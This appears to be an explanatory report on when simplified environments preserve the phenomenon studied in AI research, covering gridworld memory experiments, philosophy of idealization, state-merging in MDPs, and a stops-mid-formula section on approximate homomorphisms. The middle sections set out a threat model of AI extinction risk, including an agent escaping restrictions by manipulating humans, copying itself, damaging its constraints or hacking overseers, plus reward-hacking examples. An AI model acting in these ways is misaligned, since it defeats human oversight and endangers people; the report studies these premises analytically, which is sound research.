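# When AI research can trade realism for tractability, and how to keep the phenomenon being studied

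## What simplification offers basic research and what it risks

Basic AI research often uses settings far simpler than the world in which people use AI systems. A typical one is a gridworld, a small board of squares on which a program, the agent, moves one square at a time and collects a reward for reaching some goal. *The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a gridworld to study memory. The board holds a button and a cookie worth a reward of 1. A force turns nine in ten of the agent's attempts to move up into moves down, and pressing the button switches the force off. The best plan is to press the button and then go to the cookie. Nothing on the board shows whether the force is on, so the agent has to keep a record of the button's state, which takes only one bit.

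The researchers gave the agent that one bit and let it write a 0 or a 1 at every step. Two standard learning algorithms never learned to use it consistently. According to the researchers, this is partly because the agent can record "force off" before it has touched the button, and then acts as if the way were clear. Agents did better with a memory that could store only observations they had actually made.

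The phenomenon is the behaviour or effect that researchers want to explain, here an agent's use of stored information about something it cannot currently observe. The target system is the real or future system about which they want to draw a conclusion. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) describes a possible target system, a robot that wipes a door. Without memory, the robot would wipe forever because it could not tell whether it had already cleaned the area. Fidelity is how closely the simplified setting matches the target system, and it has to be assessed separately for each feature. The board matches the robot in one respect, that a past action changed something the present observation does not reveal, but it has no cameras, joints or wet cloth.

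Tractability is how easily and clearly researchers can run, control, analyse or prove things about a setting. In a related gridworld, where the agent must fetch a key before it can pass a door, *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) derives the minimum memory the task requires directly from the shortest path between the key and the goal, which researchers could not do for a task in a kitchen.

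An artefact is a result that the simplified setting produces and that would be absent from the target system. In *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2022) found a likely source of artefacts when they trained an agent without memory as a control. In a random maze where agents saw only a small window of their surroundings, the memoryless agent scored 0.16, while an agent with an LSTM network, a common kind of learned memory, scored 0.05. The researchers also tried five further tasks from MiniGrid, a popular family of gridworlds, with part of the board hidden. An agent without memory could solve most of them, so success on those tasks was not evidence of memory.

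A result found in a simplified setting transfers if it also holds in the target system. Toro Icarte and colleagues took a step toward testing transfer when they moved their memories from gridworlds to two Atari games. The memory of past observations roughly matched a plain buffer of recent frames in Pong and beat the LSTM in Seaquest. A variant that also stored past actions worked under one training algorithm and failed under another. These results are weak evidence about memory because almost everything that matters in those games is visible on the screen.

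Making an environment more realistic overall does not ensure that it preserves the phenomenon being studied. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that agents in three-dimensional, first-person environments often rely on perceptual shortcuts instead of long-term memory. Those environments look much more like the robot's world than a board does, but they can still fail to require long-term memory, the one feature the study was about.

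Researchers also need to name the phenomenon precisely. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) separates memory from credit assignment, which is working out which earlier action earned a later reward, and finds that some tasks designed to test one also require the other. The button-and-cookie task plausibly has this problem. An agent may fail because it doesn't remember the button, or because it never connects pressing the button with the cookie many moves later.

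### How the systems learn

All these agents learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. At each step the environment is in some state (the agent's square, plus whether the force is on), the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) works through a maze with γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the exit. An agent that gets out in about 16 steps earns a return of roughly 0.85, and one that takes 200 steps earns about 0.13. A problem is partially observable when the agent receives only an observation and not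 the full state. A policy that uses only the latest observation can then be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history.

Language models first learn in a different way, called pretraining. A neural network processes a large body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning then changes the model's behavior through further training, either on a smaller, more specific set of data or by reinforcement learning with a reward for good answers. Paischer and colleagues used a pretrained language model with 257 million parameters as the memory for their maze agents. They kept its weights fixed because a large model fine-tuned on the scarce data an agent gathers tends to overfit, meaning that it fits accidental features of those data.

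### The argument for giving up realism

The usual defence of simple settings runs as follows.

1. Basic research seeks mechanisms: the causes that produce a phenomenon, and how they work together.
2. A mechanism can operate in a simple setting.
3. A simple setting allows control, repetition and proof to a degree that the target system does not.
4. Researchers may therefore give up realism wherever the mechanism does not depend on it.

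Patterson and colleagues compare the practice with experiments on rats. Researchers time a rat in a maze to study how it learns and explores, not to find out how fast rats finish mazes. As with animals, experiments need repeating because individuals vary. When Patterson and colleagues ran 30 agents with the same algorithm in the same maze, the best and the worst differed widely, so a single run would have shown little about the algorithm. Researchers can also control conditions even more finely than with animals. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) describes two versions of a battleships game with the same rewards. One displays the hits and misses so far and the other hides them, so a drop in score between the versions points to the missing information as the cause.

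Simplification can also make proof possible, as in a task from Toro Icarte and colleagues that is small enough to work out by hand. Every state looks the same, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it performs actions A, B and C in that order. Its memory holds one saved action. Suppose the agent has learned the right sequence. With B in memory, action C earns 1, so an algorithm that updates its estimates one step at a time assigns that memory state a value of 1. Starting with A reaches this state in two moves and so has a value of γ². Starting with B reaches it in one move, and because the memory looks the same whether or not A came first, the algorithm gives that choice a larger value, γ. The agent therefore switches to starting with B and earns nothing. In the experiment, the algorithm swung back and forth between a perfect policy and a worthless one. A more realistic environment would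 not make the cause of this failure any clearer.

The ecologist Richard Levins argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that whether a simplification is legitimate depends on the state of the science as well as on the thing described. The founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, although they all knew that real environments vary. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change at all. Selection that varies between two strengths has effects somewhere between those of the two constant strengths, so including the variation would have complicated their models without helping to answer that question. By Levins's time, biologists were asking about variable environments, and the same assumption would have removed what they wanted to study.

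AI researchers also often do not know the mechanism behind a phenomenon before they run the experiment, so they cannot be sure what it depends on. They can try to list the conditions without which the phenomenon could not occur and keep those, or they can build a small diagnostic environment that isolates a single problem. Either way, some of the assumptions come from the researcher. In his memoir *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World*, Starbuck (2004), an organization theorist who spent the 1960s on experiments and simulations, argues that a simulation can reveal only the logical implications of what its builders assumed, and that they can keep changing their assumptions until the computer produces the output they want. This is a little too pessimistic about learning agents, whose behaviour regularly surprises the people who train them, but it applies fully to the environment,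 because a person wrote it.

### Why engineering for deployment is different

An engineer who installs the door-wiping robot cannot use this argument. A researcher studying one mechanism may choose a setting in which nothing else interferes, but the engineer makes a claim about everything the robot will do in a particular kitchen, where it may meet glare or a sleeping cat even if the test included neither. Levins admits that general models omit factors that have large effects only in rare cases. A theorist of population biology can accept that omission, but in deployment those rare cases are often accidents.

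Patterson and colleagues similarly distinguish scientific studies, which aim to understand an algorithm's properties, from demonstrations of engineered systems, which show what is possible. They value both and warn against confusing them. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* treats the tension between experiment and application as a matter of context, with no strict theoretical limit. That seems right for AI too. A gridworld result can help an engineer decide where to look for a fault in a robot, but it can't establish that the robot is free of that fault.

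### Three kinds of idealization

An idealization is a deliberately false assumption that makes a system easier to study. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg sorted idealizations by what scientists aim to achieve with them, and the work on memory contains an example of each kind.

In Galilean idealization, scientists introduce distortions to make a problem tractable and intend to put the detail back later. On Ernan McMullin's 1985 account, as summarised in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, scientists may use such assumptions as long as they can, at least in principle, replace them as science progresses. Toro Icarte and colleagues followed this pattern when they began with boards small enough for a table of values and then moved to Atari screens and neural networks.

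Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon, with no plan to restore the rest. The task with actions A, B and C is an example. Adding walls and colours would make it more realistic but would not help explain why the algorithm swings.

In multiple-models idealization, scientists use several models with different, even incompatible, assumptions and do not expect to merge them into one. Toro Icarte and colleagues also come close to this. Besides agents that estimate values from experience, they studied an imaginary agent that receives the exact value of every action from an oracle. On a variant of the three-action task, even this agent settled on an inferior policy when it used one of the memories, although that memory could have supported the best policy. Bad estimates explain the swinging algorithm, but they cannot be the only obstacle to finding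 the best policy.

Philosophers dispute Weisberg's scheme. Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, argues that its minimalist category is too minimal and that its multiple-models category misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important use of many models in current science. Philosophers also disagree about whether scientists must be able to remove an idealization before relying on it. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think the standard account of removal has become too idealized, and they propose a looser one based on how physicists check their models. This second dispute matters for AI because theorists sometimes reason about agents with unlimited computing power. No engineer will ever build such an agent, so if scientists may rely only on removable idealizations, results about these agents need some other support.

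### Levins's trade-off and Bonini's paradox

Levins also gave the best-known argument that some sacrifice is unavoidable. A faithful model of an ecological community, he estimated, might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations. Biologists could not measure all the parameters, computers could not solve the equations, and the solution, if anyone found it, "would have no meaning for us". Modellers want generality, realism and precision, and in his view they cannot maximize all of them at once. He described three strategies:

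- Give up generality. Fishery biologists measure one population closely and make exact short-term predictions about it. The AI counterpart is a detailed test of one robot in one kitchen.
- Give up realism. Physicists who enter biology write general equations with exact solutions and hope that the errors cancel or stay small. The comparison of γ with γ² belongs here.
- Give up precision. Levins himself preferred models that predict only directions, such as more or less, and leave the exact curves open. Toro Icarte and colleagues make a claim of this sort when they say that a larger memory tends to make learning more stable.

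Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that the three properties cannot always vary independently, which would mean that the trade-off is not necessary. Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, replies that Levins was making a pragmatic point about researchers with limited powers studying complex systems. If so, the trade-off should ease as computers improve, as it partly has in AI research.

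Giving up realism typically risks producing results that depend on a model's simplifications. Levins illustrates this with the standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is population size, r is its rate of increase and K is the number the environment can support. The equation implies that a high r leads to a smaller population on average, because it speeds up both growth below K and the crash above K. Nobody had the faster crash in mind when defining r, and adding a term for deaths from outside predators can reverse the result. Levins's remedy is to study the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but differ in their simplifications, and to trust what they agree on: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006) takes this justification for using multiple idealized models to be the core of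 Levins's article.

Faster computers do little to address Starbuck's complaint about meaning, which he calls Bonini's paradox. As a model becomes more realistic, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as obscure as the process it represents. The name comes from Charles Bonini, a fellow doctoral student who simulated the decisions of a hypothetical firm in detail. The simulation worked, and Bonini could vary the firm and its environment as he liked, but he conceded in 1963 that "we cannot pinpoint the explicit causal mechanism in the model".

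Large language models present the paradox in its purest form. A researcher with access to the weights can copy the model exactly, then run and alter the copy at will, which no ecologist can do with a forest. But the copy is no easier to understand than the original.

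## Deciding which features must be kept

To simplify a setting without losing the phenomenon, a researcher needs a way to tell which features are essential. Philosophers of science have proposed several. A small model by the economist Thomas Schelling is a good test case for these proposals because philosophers have argued about it for years.

Schelling built a model to study why racial segregation is so common in cities, which Sullivan describes in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. Coins of two kinds lie on a checkerboard with some squares empty. Each coin stands for a household that wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be of its own kind, so a coin with eight neighbours needs at least three of its kind. A coin with too few moves to the nearest empty square, and the moves continue until every coin meets the threshold. By then the board is segregated, although no household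 preferred segregation. Schelling concluded that mild individual preferences could produce segregation even without institutional racism.

Schelling's board has no rents, banks or housing laws. Whether he was justified in leaving them out depends on which features a model must share with a city.

### Factors that make a difference

Strevens (2011), in *Depth*, proposes that an explanation should keep only the causes that decide whether the phenomenon occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out his procedure, which runs roughly like this:

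1. Describe the causal influences on an event in enough detail that the event follows logically from the description.
2. Delete one statement, or replace it with a vaguer one, and check whether the event still follows.
3. Continue until any further deletion would break the derivation. Whatever remains made a difference to the event.

Suppose a rock breaks a window. The rock's spin and the angle at which it hit affect exactly how the glass shatters. A rough statement of the rock's weight and speed may be enough to determine whether the glass shatters, but explaining why a crack runs to one particular corner also requires the angle.

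The same holds for the gridworld with the button and the cookie. If the researcher is studying how the agent misuses its one bit of memory, any force strong enough to make the detour to the button worthwhile would probably work. It doesn't need to reverse exactly nine moves in ten.

Strevens also explains why scientists keep assumptions they know to be false. Under Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume. In the standard explanation, molecules are infinitely small and never collide. Real molecules do collide, but the collisions don't affect whether the gas obeys the law, and scientists tell the reader this by explicitly assuming that none occur. This is close to what Weisberg calls minimalist idealization.

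This definition of "essential" is hard to improve on, but it is much less useful for designing an experiment. The procedure starts from the full causal story, and a researcher who had that would hardly need the simplified setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that scientists do not reason this way.

Researchers can change one feature of a simple model at a time and see whether the result survives. Social scientists have done this with Schelling's board model of segregation. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, reports that segregation appears under a wide variety of assumptions, but that the model is sensitive to the sharp cut-off in the coins' preferences, even though the cut-off looks like a mere convenience. These tests only show which features matter in the model. If no version of the model includes banks, the tests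 cannot show whether banks matter to segregation in Chicago.

Strevens's account raises a further difficulty for AI, because he requires the causes covered by one explanation to be close to each other in their underlying physics. A sonic boom can break a window just as a rock can, but he doesn't let one explanation cover both merely by putting "or" between them. A small table of values and a network with billions of weights might both learn to exploit a flawed reward, yet their inner workings have little in common. Strevens does let scientists treat such workings as a black box, taking for granted that a part does what it does, but he thinks they should, in principle, be able to open the box later.

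### Classes of systems whose details do not matter

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that a simple model explains because scientists can say why a whole class of systems will show the same large-scale behaviour, and why the details that distinguish those systems are irrelevant. They deny that it explains by having features in common with real systems. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* describes such a class of systems, called a universality class, as a set that behave similarly despite possibly drastic physical differences.

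For example, physicists can simulate a fluid as a "lattice gas", in which identical particles hop between the points of a grid and bounce off each other by fixed rules. Water molecules don't move like that, but on a large scale the particles flow much as water does. On this account, a simplified setting only has to belong to the same class as the real system, and researchers may study whichever member of the class is easiest to handle.

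This would suit AI research because a gridworld agent and a language model could illustrate the same phenomenon through quite different mechanisms, but researchers would have to show that both belong to the class. Physicists have mathematical methods for showing how small-scale differences stop mattering at larger scales. AI researchers have nothing comparable for most of the behaviours they worry about, and without it, saying that two systems are in the same class only expresses the hope that a result will transfer. Schelling's board is sensitive to the sharp cut-off, so if the board and real cities do share a class, it is narrower than "places where people like to have similar neighbours".

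Another possible objection is that belonging to a class is itself a shared feature, which would bring back the view that Batterman and Rice reject. A defender can answer that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many different systems, so part of their task is to explain why the details don't matter. That answer seems right for someone who studies learning systems in general, but it is little help to an engineer who wants to know about one robot.

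### A rule for translating the result

Nguyen, in *It's not a game* (2019), argues that a model need not resemble its target. He thinks a toy model can be as accurate as a complex one if its users interpret it properly, and that the two differ mainly in how much precision they trade for generality. On this view, a model may distort features of the target without misrepresenting them, but the researcher has to keep a rule that turns facts about the model into claims about the target.

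Verreault-Julien quotes Nguyen's translation of a result from Schelling's model into a claim about cities. On the board, even low thresholds lead to segregation, almost regardless of how the coins start out and in what order they move. Translated, the result is that a city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour "has a susceptibility towards global segregation". The translation drops the board, the order of moves and the near-certainty of the outcome. The claim can be true of Chicago even if other forces there outweigh the residents' preferences.

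A similar rule could apply to the memory experiment. The agents there could record "force off" too early, which suggests that an agent that learns by trial and error what to write in its memory is susceptible to recording events that have not happened. It would be rash to conclude that robots with writable memories will fail. Stating the narrower claim lets other researchers see what they would have to check.

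The danger is that a researcher can weaken a claim until almost nothing would count against it. Verreault-Julien raises a related objection. Glass is fragile even when packaging protects it, and a city may be susceptible to segregation yet never become segregated, or become segregated for another reason. He therefore distinguishes how-actually explanations, which have the form "p because q", from how-possibly explanations, which claim only that "p because q" is possible. He thinks Schelling's model represents cities accurately but provides only a how-possibly explanation.

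Reutlinger and colleagues, in a 2018 paper that Verreault-Julien discusses, identify the missing knowledge as how the factors combine. Physicists can predict how a feather falls because they know how gravity and air resistance combine, but nobody has comparable laws for mild preferences and housing policy.

These objections count against using a susceptibility to explain something that has already happened. They matter less in safety research, where it is often useful to know about a susceptibility before anything triggers it.

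### Evidence that ties the model to the target

Sullivan argues that the main limit on understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the target. When Schelling introduced his board, no empirical evidence tied personal preferences to segregation in real cities, and the evidence researchers found years later was limited. If they had instead found that institutional racism caused all actual segregation, Schelling's model would explain none of it, even though the coins would still move in the same way. Studying the board therefore could not have shown whether the model explained real segregation.

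Sullivan writes mainly about deep neural networks. Her example is Deep Patient, which predicts illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes from medical records more accurately than its rivals. Its builders don't fully know how it reaches its predictions. Sullivan thinks scientists can still use such a network to understand disease, as long as they have evidence linking what it picks up to real causes. She points out that people can learn from Schelling's model without knowing whether it ran on a computer or a Go board. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, writes that others commonly share Sullivan's view that link uncertainty is a significant obstacle.

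If Sullivan is right, part of the usual case for simple settings is weaker than it looks. A researcher may understand every move in a gridworld but, without evidence linking it to the robot, understand very little about the robot. Sullivan gives no general standard for how much evidence is enough, because that varies with the model and the phenomenon. If the target is an AI system that no one has built yet, most of the evidence is unavailable.

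### Deriving requirements from an argument

Researchers who worry about future systems usually have an argument for why something will go wrong. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) start from such an argument and ask, for each premise, what a model would have to contain before anyone could use it to evaluate that premise.

They introduce the method with an imaginary dispute. Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob expects it to miss, and his argument has three premises, each of which yields a requirement:

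- The rocket now points directly at the Moon. A model must therefore represent the direction of the Moon and the direction of the rocket.
- The Moon will move away from its present position. In the model, then, its position must change over time.
- The rocket is too slow to arrive before that happens. The model must allow Alice and Bob to talk about how long the rocket takes to reach the Moon's original position.

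Alice and Bob can evaluate Bob's argument with a much cruder model than they would need to predict what will really happen to the rocket. The more realistic model might involve mathematics that neither of them understands. The crude one can leave out fuel and the shape of the rocket, but the Moon has to move in it, or it is no use however accurate it is in other ways.

Kovarik and colleagues then describe a model that meets all three requirements but is still uninformative because it leaves out the Moon's diameter. Rough arithmetic shows why the diameter matters. The Moon is about 384,000 km away, has a radius of about 1,740 km and moves at about 1 km per second, so it takes about 29 minutes to move by its own radius. A rocket flying in a straight line towards where the Moon's centre was at launch would have to arrive within that time, which means averaging at least about 220 km per second.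 Without the diameter, Alice and Bob could not work out how late the rocket could arrive and still hit the Moon.

The requirements are necessary but not sufficient, so the method can rule out a model but cannot establish that one is adequate. It also tests only the argument, so even if Bob's reasoning turned out to be wrong, the rocket might still miss for a reason neither of them had considered.

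### The conditions for an argument about extinction

Kovarik and colleagues apply the method to a much larger claim, an "extinction-level" version of Goodhart's law, which is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their version, almost any goal people might specify would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true, and they assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimization without claiming that anyone could build it. They label their premises A1 to A4 and the matching necessary conditions NC1 to NC4.

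Premise A1 is that people will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics. Condition NC1 therefore requires that the things people care about not be built into the environment as primitives. An environment with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" fails this condition. Its designer has already done the difficult work of defining those concepts, so the agent can't go wrong because of an imperfect definition.

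According to A2, an agent with a misspecified goal has an incentive to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify almost anything in them or take it apart for resources. NC2 therefore requires an environment in which almost every part can be changed or taken apart. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of Gather Town, a virtual space for online conferences. It has many parts, but they are inert, so an agent there would leave the furniture alone whatever its goal was.

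A3 adds that extreme disruption would kill everyone, because humans depend on their bodies and their environment. Removing people who would object might also be useful to the agent. NC3 requires the environment to allow outcomes that represent human extinction. The boat-racing game Coast Runners does not meet this condition, even though a player can crash the boat and one could interpret the crash as the captain's death. A perfect simulation of a distant region of space without humans would also fail.

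The last premise, A4, is that restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful agent. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate it with a robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. They consider four ways the robot could get out, and an environment satisfies NC4 if it allows at least one of them.

| Way around the restriction | What the robot might do | What the environment needs | Example |
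|---|---|---|---|
| Acting through others (NC4.1) | Promise a human power in return for help | Other agents or powerful optimizers that react flexibly | The negotiation game Diplomacy, played against smart humans, has flexible agents |
| Copying itself (NC4.2) | Upload its code to a nearby computer | A way for the agent to make copies of itself | Core War, in which programs fight over a virtual computer |
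| Breaking the restriction (NC4.3) | Rub out the chalk, or damage its own cameras | Restrictions that exist entirely inside the environment | The real world, where every lock is a physical object |
| Doing something unforeseen (NC4.4) | Discover a way to "hack" its human overseers | Dynamics that the agent's designer did not know about | Coast Runners, to a limited degree |

Coast Runners is in the last row because an agent playing it famously drove its boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. The game is therefore fairly good for studying unforeseen behaviour, though poor for studying extinction.

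Kovarik and colleagues also show that none of the main conditions is redundant, by finding settings that fail just one. A model of Earth built inside the game Minecraft could meet NC1 to NC3 and fail NC4. Their example for NC2 is a copy of Earth inside the shooter game Doom, in which real people control the characters and talk to each other. This setting fails NC2 because the walls and the ground are mostly inert, even though the players want to have fun, which is hard to define formally, and an agent could talk them into acting on its behalf.

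### Accuracy and proof

Two more conditions apply whatever the argument is. NC0 requires that someone designed or chose the environment mainly because it models the phenomenon reasonably accurately. Chess meets this condition as a model of the game people play for recreation, but not as a metaphor for war between medieval kingdoms. In the Moon dispute, Bob could not make up a number for the Moon's speed under NC0.

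A model's history affects how much reason there is to expect it to match its target, even though two identical environments will give identical results whoever built them and why. The history is also relevant to Starbuck's complaint that builders can adjust their assumptions until they get the output they want. NC0 is still a weak requirement, since it requires only an attempt at accuracy and not the evidence of success that Sullivan asks for.

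The other general condition, FS, stands loosely for "formally solvable". An environment meets it if an outstanding team of experts could find a strategy for each goal under study and prove that it is near-optimal. Simple decision problems and some variants of poker meet this condition, but the real world and a simulation of it that runs on Newtonian physics do not. Kovarik and colleagues treat FS more leniently than the other conditions. An environment that fails only FS can still be useful for experiments, although researchers can't prove much about it.

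FS is hard to satisfy alongside the other conditions because nearly everything they require makes an environment harder to solve. If the agent can dismantle any part of the environment, each part multiplies the number of possible situations. A hundred objects that are each either intact or in pieces allow more than 10³⁰ combinations. If "harm" is not a basic element, the experts have to work out which of those combinations are harmful. If other agents react flexibly, the best strategy depends on their responses, and an agent that can copy itself changes the number of players. Kovarik and colleagues report that none of the examples they use to compare the conditions satisfies FS.

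This does not prove that no environment could meet every condition. NC4.4, for instance, requires only that the agent's designer not know the environment's dynamics. An experimenter could keep them secret from the designer while other experts study them and prove things about them, so NC4.4 need not contradict FS. Kovarik and colleagues write only that a model meeting all the conditions may have to be highly complex.

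If it does, theorists may be unable to settle the question rigorously. Experimenters might have to build increasingly powerful AI to gather evidence, which would increase the risk they want to measure. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that existing scientific methods might therefore be unable to establish whether extinction caused by AI is a real danger.

They also suggest splitting the question into independent parts and studying each with a model of manageable complexity. One environment might test whether misspecified goals lead agents to disrupt their surroundings, and another might test whether agents get around restrictions.

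Testing the premises in separate models is more promising for critics of the argument than for its defenders. The argument requires A1, A2 and A3 all to be true, along with at least one of the four ways around restrictions, so a critic who refutes A2 in a well-chosen setting has defeated the whole argument. A defender has to show that all the premises hold together, for the same agent in the same world. Separate models can't show that by themselves, much as knowing about gravity and air resistance separately doesn't tell anyone how a feather falls.

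### An illustration: exploiting a flawed reward

The method also works on smaller questions, such as whether an agent that learns by trial and error will exploit a flawed reward. The following example was written for this report and does not come from Kovarik and colleagues.

A typical argument runs as follows. Designers reward something they can measure in place of what they really want. In some situations the two come apart. The agent can reach such a situation and earn more there than by doing what the designers wanted, so training strengthens the unwanted behaviour. A setting for testing this argument needs at least the following:

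- A separate record of what the designers wanted, which the agent never receives as a reward. Without it nobody can tell exploitation from success.
- A gap between reward and intention that the agent can reach through ordinary actions. A button labelled "cheat" would have the same defect as "help" and "harm".
- A higher return for exploiting the flaw than for doing the task properly.
- Enough exploration for the agent to come across the flaw during training. Otherwise good behaviour may only mean that it never found the flaw.
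- A flaw that the researcher chose because it resembles mistakes designers really make, as NC0 would require.

Exploiting the flaw must earn a higher return than the intended behavior, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose that reaching the goal in a gridworld gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and that the route takes about 16 moves. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the return is about 0.85. Next to the start is a faulty square that gives a reward of 0.02 every time the agent steps onto it. An agent that steps on and off forever gets this reward on every other move, so its return is 0.02(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.02/(1 − γ²), or about 1.0, which makes exploiting the flaw the better policy. With γ at 0.9, the return is only about 0.1 from the faulty square and about 0.2 from the goal, so even a perfect learner would head for the goal. A researcher who chose 0.9 might report that the agent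 resists flawed rewards, when the discount factor had produced the result.

The list does not include cameras, realistic physics, language, other agents or outcomes that represent extinction. The board can therefore be small enough to satisfy FS, and the researcher can calculate the best policy before training begins, but only because the researcher planted the flaw and knows how much reward it gives. If the question is how often agents find flaws that nobody knew about, the setting also has to meet NC4.4. A commercial video game would then be a better choice than the board, though the researcher could no longer calculate the best policy in advance.

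## When a smaller system gives the same answer

Researchers usually have to argue that a simplified setting keeps the phenomenon they are studying. Sometimes they can prove it, or build the smaller system so that a chosen quantity stays the same. The main methods preserve different things, so the choice of method depends on whether the researcher is studying the best policy, the expected return or the way training breaks down.

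### Merging equivalent states

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the expected reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s, a, s′) of then reaching state s′. "Markov" means that the rewards and probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

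Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out when a smaller MDP can replace a larger one. They use a homomorphism, a map from the large process to the small one that preserves its rewards and dynamics. A function f assigns every state to a merged state. For each state s, another function gₛ translates the actions available there into actions of the merged state, and every action of the merged state must correspond to at least one action in each of its members. The map has to satisfy two conditions:

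- R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a). State-action pairs that merge have the same expected reward.
- P′(f(s), gₛ(a), f(s′)) = Σ P(s, a, s″), where the sum runs over all states s″ that merge with s′. Pairs that merge have the same total probability of reaching each merged group, although they may reach different members of it.

An agent on a 10 by 10 board can move north, south, east or west, and earns a reward of 1 for entering the goal in the top right corner, at column 10, row 10. The board is symmetric about the diagonal through the goal, so a researcher can fold it along that line. The cell at column 3, row 7 then merges with the cell at column 7, row 3. Moving east from the first leads to (4, 7), and moving north from the second leads to (7, 4). Those two cells also merge, so "east" in one cell and "north" in the other become the same action. The 10 cells on the diagonal have no partner and the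 other 90 form 45 pairs, which leaves 55 states instead of 100.

Ravindran and Barto prove that such a merger preserves the optimal value of every state. The proof is by induction on the number of steps the agent has left. With one step left, the value is the reward, which is equal for merged pairs by the first condition. Now suppose the values agree with n steps left. With n + 1 steps left, merged pairs have the same reward and, by the second condition, the same chance of reaching each group, whose members all have the same value by assumption. The values therefore agree for any number of steps.

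The agent also has to translate the folded board's policy back to the original board, which Ravindran and Barto call lifting the policy. Away from the diagonal, each action on the folded board corresponds to a single action on the original. At (5, 5), north and east lead to cells that merge, so they count as one action on the folded board. When the folded policy picks that action, the lifted policy chooses north half the time and east the other half. If a policy is optimal on the folded board, its lifted version is optimal on the original. According to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), later work showed that any policy on the folded board, optimal or not, has the same value as its lifted version.

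Translating the actions makes the fold possible. In an earlier method by Dean and Givan, two states are equivalent only if each action has an equivalent effect in both. When the whole top row is the goal, the agent's column makes no difference, so their method shrinks a 10 by 10 board to a single column of 10 states. But it cannot shrink the board at all when the goal is a corner, because "east" does not have an equivalent effect in (3, 7) and (7, 3). Similar symmetries occur in less artificial problems. In CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) uses the left-right reflection, which makes pushing left when the pole leans left equivalent to pushing right when it leans right.

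### What an exact reduction leaves out

A homomorphism preserves more than a researcher needs if only the best route matters. On the board with the corner goal, merging all cells that are the same number of moves from the goal would leave 19 states, for distances 0 to 18, and "move closer" would still be the best policy. This merger is not a homomorphism, because cells at the same distance can respond differently to actions. An agent at (5, 10), on the top edge, can bump into the wall and remain five moves from the goal. At (7, 8), which is also five moves away, every action changes the distance. The 19-state board therefore can't be used to study how often an untrained agent hits walls, although it still works for studying the best route.

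Recent papers loosen the definition of a homomorphism. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) defines a class of abstractions that contains every homomorphism and proves that some members are not homomorphisms. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats two processes as homomorphic if their value functions are linearly related, with the aim of keeping the policy optimal in the original problem.

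However, even an exact homomorphism can change how fast an agent learns. On the folded board, each visit to the merged state teaches the agent about both (3, 7) and (7, 3), so it will probably learn faster than an agent that must learn about each cell separately. This helps engineers, and *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses homomorphisms to study how much experience agents need in problems with symmetries. But a researcher who measured learning speed on the folded board would get the wrong answer for the full board.

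Finding a reduction can also take a lot of computation. Ravindran and Barto outline an algorithm that first groups state-action pairs by reward, then keeps splitting the groups until the probabilities match. They warn that this may take as long as solving the original problem. The algorithm also requires the full list of rewards and probabilities, which nobody has for a kitchen.

### Nearly equivalent states

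Few realistic problems have exact symmetries. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, change their gridworld so that moving east succeeds with probability 0.9 and moving north with probability 0.8. An agent whose move fails stays where it is. The two halves no longer match, but a researcher can still fold the board and average the probabilities, so the merged action succeeds with probability 0.85.

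They also bound the return an agent could lose by using the best policy from the averaged board. The bound is

2/(1 − γ) × (K_r + γ/(1 − γ) × δ × K_p/2),

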